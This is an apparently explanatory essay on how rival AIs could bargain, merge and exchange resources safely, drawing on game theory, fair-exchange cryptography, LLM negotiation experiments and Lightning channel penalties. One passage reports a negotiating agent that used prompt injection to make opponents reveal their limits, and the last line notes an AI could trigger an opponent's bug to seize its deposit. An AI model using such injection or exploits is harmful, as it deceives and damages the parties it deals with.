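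Most of the strategy comes before T. An AI can commit to part of its program, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest for later. It can prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other side's commitments.

A bargainer can gain by staying ignorant of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Before she can, Bob might commit to a very high demand, expecting her to adapt to it. If Alice makes it clear that she won't learn of his commitment until she has made her own, he has less reason to commit to a high demand. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky, since Bob might do the same. They could then each commit to a high demand without having seen the other's.

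DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs maximise expected utility, commit at the same moment, have accurate beliefs about each other, or reach a Nash equilibrium. This makes the model more realistic than the theory of program equilibrium, but harder to derive predictions from. The model is qualitative, and DiGiovanni left its main implications for later posts.

The 2026 model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither AI has private information. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. DiGiovanni thinks private information and imperfect credibility are realistic but doubts that they would change which measures against conflict are most promising. In Abreu and Gul's model, however, the standoff arises entirely because neither player knows whether the other is obstinate, which is private information. The 2026 model therefore fits AIs that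 can show each other their commitments better than AIs that have to guess them.

A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* asked whether two AIs that each commit to 51% have to end up with nothing. The commenter proposed that each AI instead destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty increases the other side's penalty, but the shares converge to 47% each.

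The second penalty deters an AI from making a high demand in the hope that the other will give in. Without it, an AI could demand 70% and still keep 49% if it met a tough opponent. With it, losses grow quickly as both demands rise. If both AIs demand 55%, each keeps 35%. If both demand 60%, each keeps 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither keeps anything. The rule handles small disagreements about fairness much better than an ultimatum does, but it works only if each AI can destroy part of what the other holds.

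### Making a clash less harmful

Another approach lets both AIs bargain as stubbornly as they like and changes only what happens if they clash. Game theorists call such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever they were going to do. For example, two parties about to fight over territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead. Each side would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, without the damage of fighting.

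*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when AIs would want to adopt such a change. In its example, two AIs schedule a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second owner gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each owner 1. If the AIs pick different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Suppose each AI expects the other to give up its favourite slot only if its opponent will never give way. Each then does best to submit a program that always picks its own favourite. The meeting doesn't happen, even though both programs are rational choices given these expectations.

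The remedy is to wrap each program in another one that renegotiates. It works roughly like this:

1. The outer program checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its original program as usual.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, each outer program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both sides. The list can depend on how the other program makes its own.
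4. If the lists overlap, the programs carry out one of the best outcomes on both. If they don't, the original result stands.

In the scheduling example, the programs could replace every clash with slot 3, so that each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

Choosing the improvement could start a new dispute, because each AI would prefer a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the AIs can avoid part of this problem. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Under the conditions the proof assumes, each AI is willing to use a program that guarantees both sides at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, as long as both AIs use such a program. In the scheduling example, that lowest payoff is 1.

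A can accept such outcomes without strengthening B's bargaining position, because they give B no more than B could have had by surrendering completely. If A also accepted outcomes better for B, B might insist on those and refuse the ones A prefers.

The guarantee protects against ruinous wars but adds little when a failed negotiation only means no deal. Suppose two AIs dispute 20 units, and a fight would destroy those units and leave each AI 30 worse off. The worst efficient outcome for A is getting 0 while B takes all 20. The guarantee lifts both AIs from −30 to 0 if they clash, though an even split would have given them 10 each. If a clash simply meant no deal, each would get 0 anyway, and the guarantee would add nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be improved in general, since players may hold beliefs under which they would refuse to guarantee each other more.

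The proof requires that the AIs can read each other's programs and recognise one that renegotiates. They must know each other's payoffs, and each must choose the program with the highest expected utility given its beliefs, which may be wrong. They need a consistent rule for picking one outcome when their lists share several. An AI that is indifferent between a longer and a shorter list must choose the longer one. Each AI must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the outcomes that provide the guarantee.

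The condition about punishment is the hardest to accept. B's program can detect that A has added a safety net, so B has less to fear from a clash. B might then offer a shorter list and hope to get more. A could try to prevent this by adding the safety net only if B's list is no shorter than it would otherwise be, but the 2024 theorem does not prove that this works.

Even so, the result shows that an AI doesn't have to choose between looking reasonable and being safe. It can keep its original program, however stubborn, and wrap it in a program that renegotiates. The other side then needs to know what the combined program does, so it must again confirm which code is in control.

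### Whether firmness pays for language models

Experiments with negotiating language models partly test these ideas. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, studied how well agents resist requests for money. One agent held $100 and had instructions to keep as much as possible, though it could give some away if that seemed reasonable. The other tried to raise money for a cause, without threats or deception. Each agent had up to ten turns. Fifteen agents played every other agent in both roles, in 1,049 games.

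The identity of the agent that held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, while the identity of the agent that asked for it explained 2%. Part of this gap came from a few extreme agents, but without them the figures were still 22% and 4%.

Agents that refused the first request more often tended to lose less overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73 across the fifteen agents. Holders that first gave $5 or less went on to lose everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% for those that first gave between $25 and $50. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of first requests but still gave away just 10.8% of its money, because its first concessions were small.

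Training could make these agents more or less firm, perhaps without their developers intending it. Sadab and colleagues trained one small model on 8,000 persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals, and the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. They trained another small model to imitate two agents that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

This experiment makes firmness look better than it would in a real bargain, because there was no surplus. The holder lost every dollar it gave away, so it could refuse everything without losing anything. When two AIs could both gain from a deal, they can lose that gain by refusing too much.

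*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) gives an example of a bargainer losing out by overreaching. Three language-model representatives voted on plans that gave points to the groups they represented. If the vote failed, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first, who controlled the ballot, proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted against it because its group would get 42 points without a deal, and the vote failed. The first representative's group got 41 points, 10 fewer than under the plan the second had asked for. Another plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the first group even more and still left every group better off than no deal. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often models overreach.

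Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested different styles of negotiation on a much larger scale. They invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations. In some, a buyer and a seller only haggled over the price of a chair. In others, a landlord and a tenant, or a recruiter and a job candidate, could both gain by trading concessions on different issues. They used another model to score each set of instructions for dominance and warmth.

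In negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents earned more points for themselves but created less total value. Dominance did not significantly affect whether agents reached a deal. Warm agents earned less per deal but made more deals, and they earned more overall in negotiations with several issues. These effects were statistically significant at the 1% level, but in a sample this large, that doesn't mean they were big.

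*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of deals an agent closes is a poor guide to how well it bargains. The study tested 13 models as buyers or sellers against a simulated bargainer with a hidden price limit and fixed rules of behaviour. When a deal was possible, the leading models nearly always closed one, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won.

None of these experiments let an agent prove that it was rational or obstinate, so they test firmness more directly than the value of being hard to predict. The 2025 competition comes closest to testing the latter. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. Those opponents got poor deals, and their ratings put it in the bottom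 4% for opponent satisfaction. The agent with the best combined results planned carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep those plans from its opponent. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still claimed more value than about 93% of the other agents.

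## Handing over resources when someone must move last

After two AIs agree on their shares, they still have to hand over the resources, and one of them must go last unless both act at exactly the same moment. The sceptic in the 2017 thread objected to the final step of the merger for this reason. If A shuts down at the agreed time and B stays on, A can no longer do anything about it.

How much B gains from this depends on what it still controls. An AI needs a computer and electricity, which are among the resources it agreed to hand over. If B has transferred everything else, it is one machine facing a successor that controls almost everything the two AIs used to own and can cut B's power. Instead of shutting themselves down, the original AIs can each give the successor control of the machines they run on, and the successor can then switch both AIs off. B might still have a hidden copy somewhere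 else, but finding it would take inspection, and better timing wouldn't help.

The rest of the transfer has the same weakness as the shutdown, because B can wait for A's resources to arrive and then keep its own. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. Two parties each have something the other wants, and they need a procedure that ends with either both getting what they want or neither getting anything.

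### Why messages alone are not enough

Suppose A and B want to sign a contract by sending messages, and neither wants to be bound while the other is free. In 1980, Even and Yacobi pointed out that some message gives A the last thing it needs to have B's valid signature, and a different message does the same for B. If messages arrive one at a time, one of these two arrives first, and whoever receives it can stop replying. Adding more rounds only changes which message that is.

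This argument assumes that only two parties are involved, that they take turns, and that a signature is worthless until it is complete. Cryptographers have tried to avoid the last assumption by having both sides reveal their signatures gradually. If one side stops early, each needs about the same amount of computation to work out the rest of the other's signature. This is fair only if both have similar computing power, which an AI can't assume of a rival.

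*A fair protocol for signing contracts* calls a protocol fair if, at every stage, a party whose signature the other side already has only has to be almost certain, not completely certain, of getting the other's in return. Even this is impossible without a trusted third party, but the third party needs to do very little. The paper's protocol uses a judge who never hears of the contract if both sides are honest, and otherwise settles the matter with a simple calculation, without needing to remember earlier verdicts. The protocol stays fair even when one side has far more computing power. However, a signature is valuable because a court will enforce it, so two AIs that no court can control would need a judge that can move the resources itself.

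The problem remains even if messages are fast and reliable and the two AIs have synchronised clocks. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) study a model in which messages arrive on a known schedule but participants may behave maliciously. They prove that fair exchange is impossible in this model unless there is an identified participant that everyone trusts beforehand, and that even then it requires a further assumption. Similarly, if A and B agree to shut down at noon, B can keep running past noon even if their clocks match to the microsecond.

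### Flipping a coin with a rival

Two AIs might also want to settle something by lottery, such as the weights in the joint successor. With the method described earlier, in which each side submits a 0 or a 1, a side that sees the other's number before submitting its own can choose the result.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties removes this advantage completely. He assumed that each party has its own private source of random numbers and a limited amount of computing time, and that they exchange messages for r rounds. He also assumed that if one party quits, the other still has to produce a result. (Otherwise, a party could cancel any toss that was going against it.)

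At every round, then, each party has a default result, the one it would announce if the other quit at that point. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so they agree only by chance. By the end, they should agree every time. The messages in between must have brought them together, and a cheat can take advantage of this. It plays honestly up to some round, works out its own default, and then quits either at once or one message later, depending on what the default is. Cleve considered 4r cheats of this kind, plus one that quits at the very start, and calculated how far each moves the honest party's result away from 50:50. If honest parties always agree in the end, the average over all these cheats is at least

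1 / (8r + 2)

so at least one of them achieves that much. With 10 rounds, it can raise the chance of the result it wants from 50% to at least 51.2%. With 1,000 rounds, the guaranteed advantage falls to about 0.012 percentage points. The cheat needs hardly more computing power than an honest party, since it mostly just follows the protocol.

Cleve also described a protocol that comes fairly close to this limit. The parties toss many coins and go by the majority. B first sends its random bits, one for each round, in encrypted form. In each round, A sends a bit of its own, B sends the key that unlocks one of its bits, and the two bits together make one toss. If B withholds a key, A finishes the remaining tosses with random bits. B can therefore spoil only one toss, which rarely changes the majority. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it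 tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Cryptographers took more than twenty years to find a protocol that matches Cleve's limit.

For a bargain between AIs, this result is much less serious than the one about signatures. If a lottery decides who gets 20 units, an advantage of 0.012 percentage points is worth about 0.0025 units. Most AIs could accept a loss that small, but a party that hands over everything and gets nothing back may not survive.

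### What a jointly monitored site changes

The merger takes place at a site that both AIs watch, but B can still see A's resources arrive and keep its own. The machine at the site can make the exchange fairer by holding whatever arrives first until the rest arrives, if both AIs have inspected the machine and trust its program.

| Problem | Assumption behind the impossibility | What a trusted machine at the site can do |
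|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | Each message goes straight to the other party, and one party's signature is complete first | Keep both signatures until it has the two of them, then release them together |
| Fair exchange on a known schedule | There is no participant that everyone trusts beforehand | Serve as that participant |
| Flipping a coin | Random numbers come only from the two parties, and either can quit before the result | Toss the coin itself, after both parties have committed their resources |

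The site doesn't need to relax the assumption that a party may behave maliciously. But all three improvements depend on the machine being trustworthy, and they cover only what the machine controls, so B would still control a weapon it keeps on the other side of the planet.

### Swapping in slices

Without such a machine, the obvious precaution is to hand resources over a little at a time. The third step of the 2017 merger was a gradual transfer of this kind.

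Gradual transfer is meant to solve a problem that appears in even the simplest trade. Benjamin (2008), in *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange*, starts from a game in which one party hands something over and the other then decides how much to give back. If both care only about themselves and there is no contract or repetition, the second party gives nothing back, so the first hands nothing over. Benjamin asks how far the second party's altruism or sense of fairness can make the trade possible. That could work between AIs too, but the first AI would have to know the second's aims, which are what the second finds hardest to prove.

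Now the AIs in the resource swap each divide their stock into ten slices. A slice is worth 1 to its original owner and 3 to the other AI, so each AI starts with 10 and would have 30 after a complete swap. In every round, both are supposed to hand over one slice, and if either fails to, the swap stops for good. The table shows what happens if A is honest and B keeps its slice in a particular round.

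| Round in which B cheats | B ends with | A ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 21 | 17 |
| 9 | 29 | 25 |
| 10 | 31 | 27 |
| Never | 30 | 30 |

If B cheats, it keeps one slice, worth 1 unit to it, but loses the 2 units it would have gained in each later round. If it cheats in round 5, for example, it keeps 1 unit and loses 10. Trading in slices also limits A's loss. A ends up 1 unit worse off than with no deal if B cheats in the first round, and is already ahead if B cheats in any later round. If they had swapped everything at once, B could have cheated and left A with nothing.

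The swap breaks down in round 10, because no later rounds remain and each AI gains 1 by keeping its last slice. Since both will keep their slices in round 10, neither has a reason to hand one over in round 9. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, as it does in the 100 repeated swaps between two AIs that know each other to be rational. Neither AI hands over anything, and each ends with 10.

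Thinner slices don't change the logic. With 1,000 slices, the temptation in the last round is only 0.01, but it is still more than zero. What thinner slices do change is the price of removing the temptation. Suppose each AI receives a bonus only if the whole swap is completed. To make B honest at the end, the bonus must be worth more than the last slice, which means more than 10 if they swap everything at once, more than 1 with ten slices and more than 0.01 with a thousand. Once the last round is secure, the earlier ones are too, because a cheat would lose the later gains and the bonus. (Both AIs refusing to trade is still an equilibrium, so each must also expect the other to go through with it.)

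The prospect of further business can discourage cheating, as a bonus can. If B would lose a future deal worth 20 by cheating, and thinks that deal otherwise has more than a 5% chance of happening, it expects to lose more than 1 unit by keeping its last slice. This helps two AIs that continue trading, but is less useful in a merger because neither original AI exists afterwards to do further business.

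Uncertainty about which round is the last can also deter cheating. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance of another. B gains 1 by cheating but loses 2 for each further round it could have expected. If the chance of another round is one third, B can expect half a round more, so the gain and loss are equal. If the chance is any higher, B does better by being honest. This suits AIs that trade something they keep producing, such as computing time, but not a single swap of two known stocks, where both sides can count the slices that are left.

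### Planning a safe sequence

In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, Sandholm and Lesser (1995) studied when software agents can trade in this way with nobody to enforce the deal. The question was practical because an agent that has taken the goods can vanish by ending its own process, and the victim may never learn who owned it. In 1999, Sandholm noted in *eMediator* that companies that hold the payment until the goods arrive charged about 5% of the price.

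A sequence of deliveries is safe, in their sense, if at every step each party gains more from the rest of the exchange than from disappearing with what it has. For a sale in which the buyer can pay in amounts of any size, this comes down to a simple condition on each delivery:

cost of this delivery to the seller ≤ surplus still to come after it + what the two parties would lose in reputation by cheating

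Suppose a seller has ten files that each cost it 1 to supply and are worth 3 to the buyer. After the first file is delivered, the other nine will still produce a surplus of 18, so the first file could safely cost the seller as much as 18. After the last file, no surplus remains, so the sale is safe only if the two parties would together lose at least 1 in reputation by cheating. The seller should therefore deliver costlier items earlier.

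Sandholm built a planner on this principle as part of an online trading system, though programmers were still coding its algorithms in 1999. The user enters how the buyer's value and the seller's costs build up as the goods arrive, and how much each side would give up to avoid damaging its reputation. The planner is designed to look for a safe sequence with as few deliveries as possible, and to warn the user if no safe sequence exists. The search is fast if the deliveries are independent, but it can become intractable if they are interdependent, for example if one part of a machine is useless without another. The method suits information and computing services best, because they are easy to divide.

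The condition also suggests a way to secure the last step without relying on reputation, which is to end with something its owner loses nothing by giving. The seller could send an encrypted file, collect the full payment, and only then send the key. A self-interested seller gains nothing by keeping the key, so it has no reason to cheat. But it has no reason to send the key either, and a malicious or faulty seller could leave the buyer with a useless file.

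*(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (Sandholm and Wang, 2002) compares many such arrangements within one framework, including slicing and methods based on reputation or on locking goods. It covers exchanges with a trusted third party, without one, and with one that steps in only if the exchange fails. Sandholm and Wang found that whether safe exchange is possible depends on how general the exchange has to be and on whether the parties have, or can create, the right kind of item to exchange. An impossibility proof for exchange in general may therefore not apply to two AIs' particular assets, so they should check whether those assets allow a safe exchange.

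### Never quite finishing

Another way to avoid a last slice is to keep making the slices smaller. Suppose each AI hands over half of what it has left in every round. If each has R units left, an honest B gains 2R from the rest of the swap. If B cheats, it gets only half of A's remaining stock, worth 1.5R to it. Honesty is better in every round because part of the swap always remains. After ten rounds, each AI has less than a thousandth of its original stock left to hand over. The incentive to be honest fails only when the remaining piece can't be divided, and by then a very small bonus is enough to complete the swap.

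In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) developed a general model of this kind of cooperation. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period. A higher level makes the player who chooses it worse off and the other better off, and neither player can ever lower its level. One of their examples is disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

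The ban on going back stops players from withdrawing cooperation they have already given, whether to cheat or to punish a cheat. They can punish only by refusing to cooperate further. If they jumped straight to full cooperation, they would have nothing left to refuse, so cooperation has to rise in steps. Lockwood and Thomas think Schelling may have been the first to notice this, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. They prove that in any symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation, the level of cooperation keeps rising and never reaches its limit.

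In a numerical example, a player who cooperates at level c with a partner at level d gets d − c²/2 per period, and a payoff one period later is worth 80% as much as the same payoff now. Full cooperation is level 1. The best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and slowly approaches 0.8. It stays short of full cooperation because, near level 1, another step brings almost no joint benefit, while each player can still gain noticeably by holding back. The players lose little from this, since each gets 0.48 per period at level 0.8, compared with 0.5 at level 1.

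If benefits and costs rise in a straight line up to the efficient level, as they do in the swap, cooperation can get arbitrarily close to that level when the players are patient enough. Below a certain degree of patience, they don't cooperate at all. Lockwood and Thomas also let the players move in turn instead of simultaneously. Taking turns can only narrow the range of results they can achieve, but for very patient players, the best symmetric result is almost the same. A patient AI with many small steps ahead of it therefore has little reason to worry about who goes first.

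### Putting the slices into a joint successor

In a swap, A hands its slices to B, who can use them at once, whereas in a merger A hands them to the successor. If the successor has a fallback clause that makes it act for A when B fails to deliver, B can't use A's slices until B has delivered its own.

In the merger where each AI has 50 units and would get 60 from the completed deal, suppose they transfer their resources in ten slices of 5. If B stops partway, the successor uses A's slices for A and B's for B. B then ends with 50 whenever it stops, and with 60 if it finishes. Stopping loses B 10 units even in the last round, so backward induction gives it no reason to stop earlier. The surplus works as the completion bonus that the swap lacked. The successor must not distribute any gains early, because if B had already received its extra 10 units by round 9, it would lose nothing by stopping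 there.

The merger also makes it harder for B to demand better terms halfway through. If A delivers a large asset directly to B before being paid, B can offer to pay only half. Sandholm and Lesser found that slicing hinders this kind of unfair renegotiation, since neither side is ever far ahead. With the fallback clause, neither side is ahead at all, so B's threat to stop is no stronger in round 9 than it was before they started.

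If the clause works perfectly, the AIs don't need to transfer resources in slices to keep each other honest. Each could transfer everything at once, in either order. Slices still help find mistakes. If the successor has a bug that loses whatever it receives, A finds out after losing 5 units instead of 50. Slices protect much less against sabotage, because a flaw B hid in the successor could stay inactive until A's last slice has arrived.

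### Assets that cannot be divided, and defences in transit

Some assets can't be handed over in parts. A command system for A's weapons, for example, may work only as a whole. In a direct swap, the owner can hand over such an asset early, while the surplus still to come is larger than what the owner gives up. If the asset is worth more than the whole surplus, no order of transfers is safe without an outside penalty for cheating. In a merger, a successor with a fallback clause can hold an indivisible asset as easily as a divisible one, so the danger lies in the handover.

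Suppose that part of A's defences stops working while the successor takes control of them. Say that B would end up with 40 units by attacking A at full strength, and with 90 by attacking A when it has no defences. If the value of an attack rises evenly between the two, then with a fraction d of A's defences out of action, B gets

40 + 50d

by attacking, compared with 60 from completing the merger. Attacking pays once d is above 0.4. If A transfers its defences in ten equal parts, with only one part out of action at a time, an attack is worth 45 and B does better to continue. If A's defences depend on a single command system, d jumps from 0 to 1 during the handover, and an attack is worth 90. The fallback clause is no help here, because B's best move is to attack before the successor can defend anyone.

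A could reduce this risk by having the successor run a second copy of the command system before A switches off its own, which may be easy if the system is software. Otherwise, the two AIs could transfer their means of attack first, in small alternating steps, and transfer their defences only once neither has much left to attack with. This fails if a single indivisible system serves for both attack and defence, because one side must then be exposed before the other. In the example, attacking at that moment would gain B 30 units more than the merger, so A would want B to have already placed a deposit of at least 30 units outside B's control, which B would lose if it attacked.

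## Deposits that go to the injured side

With a perfect fallback clause, B's refusal to complete the merger leaves A with 50 units, 10 fewer than the completed deal would have given it. Suppose B has already left a deposit of more than 10 units with a holder that pays it to A if B refuses. A then ends up with more than 60, so B's refusal helps A even compared with the completed deal. The 2017 claim that any deviation will help the other side needs a deposit like this but doesn't include one.

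### How large the deposit has to be

A deposit can deter B from cheating, and it can compensate A if B cheats anyway. The same object may be worth different amounts to the two AIs, so let D_B be its value to B and D_A its value to A. It deters a self-interested B if

D_B > B's payoff from deviating − B's payoff from completing the deal

and it leaves A better off than the completed deal if

D_A > A's payoff from the completed deal − A's payoff after the deviation

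The table applies both conditions to deviations from earlier examples. (In the last row, a successful attack leaves A with nothing.)

| What B does | Deposit that deters B: more than | Deposit that leaves A better off: more than |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to transfer in the merger | 0 (B already loses 10) | 10 |
| Keeps its stock in the swap after A hands over | 1 | 3 |
| Attacks while A's defences are down | 30 | 60 |

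The first condition compares two of B's payoffs, so it works only if B makes the same comparison and A knows roughly what the payoffs are. Suppose B posts a deposit of 2 in the swap. A self-interested B will hand over its stock, because keeping it would gain 1 but forfeit the 2. But if B keeps its stock because of a bug, A gets only 2 instead of the 3 it was promised. The second condition contains only A's payoffs, which A knows. With a deposit above 3, A gets more than it was promised if B keeps its stock, whether B is malicious, confused or broken.

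However, B owns only 50 units, so it cannot deposit the 60 that would make up for a successful attack. A deposit also covers only what happens after B has posted it. If B refuses to post one, there is no deal and A still has 50. So even with deposits, the 2017 claim can hold only once they are in place.

### Hostages

The older name for such a deposit is a hostage. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) quotes an example that Schelling gave in 1960. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. He has no reason to trust the prisoner's promise to stay silent. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has nothing to confess, do something blackmailable in front of the kidnapper. The secret deters the prisoner from talking, but if he talks anyway, the kidnapper still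 goes to prison and gets no compensation.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes between commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, and threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. In later work, he also separated a hostage's value to its giver from its value to its receiver.

Raub illustrates the difference with an employer who pays for training and fears that the employee will then leave. The employee could buy a house near the office, which makes leaving expensive but gives the employer nothing if the employee leaves anyway. Or the employee could sign a contract to repay part of the training costs if they leave, which would also partly compensate the employer.

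Compensation matters more when a deal can fail through nobody's fault, for example because the employee falls ill. In Raub's model, if such accidents are likely, the employer needs a hostage that has some value to the employer. But if an honest party can lose its hostage by accident, it won't agree to post a very valuable one. In the merger, suppose an honest B has a probability e of failing to transfer because of some malfunction, and loses its deposit D when that happens. B gains from taking part only if

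60(1 − e) + (50 − D)e > 50

which means that D must be less than 10(1 − e)/e. With a 25% chance of a malfunction, B would post at most 30 units. At 50%, it would post less than 10, which is too little to compensate A fully.

Posting a hostage can also be evidence about the party that posts it, but in Raub's model this requires that a reliable party give up less by posting it than an unreliable one would. For example, an employee with other job offers gives up bargaining power by moving close to one employer, while an employee without any gives up little. If a cheat gives up no more by posting a deposit than an honest AI does, the other side can't tell from its willingness to post one which it is.

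A hostage can fail to secure an agreement when the holder overestimates what the hostage is worth to the giver. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how John Marshall gave his son William to King Stephen of England to guarantee an agreement. When Stephen took his army elsewhere, John brought in supplies and hired troops. Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, but John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen would have gained nothing by killing William, and could not bring himself to do it.

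In one laboratory experiment, 216 participants played two-player prisoner's dilemmas in which they could post a hostage. The games had different payoffs, and in some of them posting carried a cost or brought a bonus. Even when posting a hostage and cooperating formed a Nash equilibrium, players reliably did both only if the game also met the maximin criterion, which favours the option with the best worst case. A cost of posting significantly deterred players, while a bonus made no difference. These players apparently wanted protection that did not depend on the other player acting sensibly. Raub similarly reports that, in several other experiments, hostages that compensated the injured side had a strong effect on trust and cooperation.

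### Making a party that quits pay the others

A deposit needs someone to hold it and pay it out. Cryptographers who designed such schemes used to rely on a court, a bank or an electronic cash system. Bitcoin gave them an alternative, because a large network of computers maintains its record of payments, and a payment can carry conditions on who may collect it and when.

*Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) uses these conditions to make someone reveal a secret by a deadline or lose money. Its main example is a lottery between two players who each stake 1 coin. Each player picks a secret and publishes a hash of it, which fixes the secret without revealing it. The two secrets together determine the winner, who needs both to collect the 2 coins.

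A player who finds out that it has lost gains nothing by withholding its secret, since its stake is already in the pot. It might still withhold the secret out of spite, and the winner could then never collect. Each player therefore also posts a deposit of 2 coins. It gets the deposit back if it reveals its secret in time; otherwise the deposit goes to the other player. If B withholds its secret, A loses its stake of 1 but receives 2, so A ends up 1 coin ahead, as if it had won. A is never worse off than if B had finished the game, whatever B's reason for stopping. The second condition above determines the size of the deposit, since no deposit is needed to deter a player who cares only about money.

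This is consistent with Cleve's proof that two parties cannot toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages, because B can still prevent a result. B now has to pay A for doing so. The drawback is the size of the deposits. With N players, each must lock up N(N − 1) stakes, which is 90 stakes each for ten players.

Two groups soon extended such penalties from lotteries to arbitrary calculations, according to *How to Use Bitcoin to Play Decentralized Poker* (Kumaresan, Moran and Bentov, 2017). One solution, in Bentov and Kumaresan's *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, is built from payments that the receiver can claim by publishing a particular piece of information before a deadline. Otherwise the money goes back to the sender.

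Suppose A and B want to calculate something from private data that neither will show the other. A standard cryptographic procedure first gives each of them half of the answer, in a form that reveals nothing without the other half. They then continue as follows, with q as the agreed penalty:

1. A deposits q coins, which B can claim by publishing both halves before a late deadline.
2. B deposits q coins, which A can claim by publishing A's half before an earlier deadline.
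3. A publishes its half and collects B's q coins.
4. B now has both halves. It publishes its own and collects A's q coins.

Both end up with the answer and as much money as they started with. If A stops before the third step, both get refunds and neither learns anything. If B stops after the third step, B knows the answer and A doesn't, but A keeps q coins. The order of the deposits matters because if B deposited first, A could publish its half and take the q coins without having deposited anything, leaving an honest B q coins short.

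Under the scheme, B's deviation helps A only if q is more than the answer was worth to A. In larger groups, the players deposit in a chain, and the last of n players must deposit n − 1 times the penalty.

### The penalty in a Lightning channel

Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, has used a penalty of this kind since 2018. Two parties lock coins in a shared channel and can then pay each other many times by changing the agreed split, without recording every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger. *Payout Races and Congested Channels* (2024) describes how the parties exchange signed balances and the keys that cancel old ones. Either party could later cheat by publishing an old balance that suits it better.

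Take a channel of 10 coins, in which A first holds 8 and B holds 2:

1. **Opening.** A and B lock the 10 coins so that spending them takes both signatures. Each also receives a closing transaction that the other has already signed, so either can close the channel alone.
2. **The old balance.** A's closing transaction pays 2 coins to B and 8 to A. A has to wait for an agreed delay before it can spend its 8 coins, but B does not have to wait out that delay.
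3. **The new balance.** A pays B 5 coins, so A now has 3 and B has 7. They sign new closing transactions, and A gives B a revocation key for the old one.
4. **The cheat.** A publishes the old transaction anyway. B receives 2 coins, and A's 8 coins are stuck until the delay is over.
5. **The penalty.** B notices and uses the revocation key to take the 8 coins. B ends up with all 10 coins and A with none.

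A's deviation has left B with 3 coins more than the honest balance would have. But if B doesn't react before the delay ends, A keeps 8 coins and B loses 5.

Whether A should try this depends on the probability c that B reacts in time. Cheating gives A 8 × (1 − c) coins on average, compared with 3 for an honest close, so A does better by closing honestly if c is above 62.5%. The 3 coins that A still owns serve as its deposit. If A had already spent them, it would have nothing to lose by cheating, even if B were certain to react in time. If each side had to keep at least 1 coin in the channel, A would still have that coin to lose after spending the rest, and cheating would be unprofitable if c were above 87.5%.

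### How often Lightning's penalties occur

Kumar (2026), in *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, searched Bitcoin's ledger from January 2018 to October 2026 and found 523,815 cases in which one party closed a channel alone. In 950 of them, about one in 550, the other party collected a penalty. The penalties totaled 11.4 bitcoins, and until September 2026 a typical month had two.

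Such a low number could mean that the penalty deters almost everyone, or that many victims never noticed, because an unchallenged old balance looks like an ordinary closure on the ledger. Kumar's count is consistent with both explanations.

About a third of the 950 penalties came from a single week. Between 28 September and 5 October 2026, parties to 306 channels published old balances, and all of them lost their coins within 120 blocks, or roughly 20 hours. The same funder had opened 305 of these channels shortly before and collected the penalties, 3.18 bitcoins in total. The pattern matches a bug in Core Lightning, a program for running Lightning. Its developers had released a fix on 19 September, but affected versions could still publish a cancelled balance by mistake.

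If the bug explains the closures, the penalty worked as proposed in the 2017 comment. It paid the other side without anyone having to establish why the deviation had happened. It also took money from parties that may not have meant to cheat. Kumar notes that the ledger doesn't show whether the funder caused the closures. An AI that found a bug in its opponent could trigger the bug to collect the opponent's deposit.

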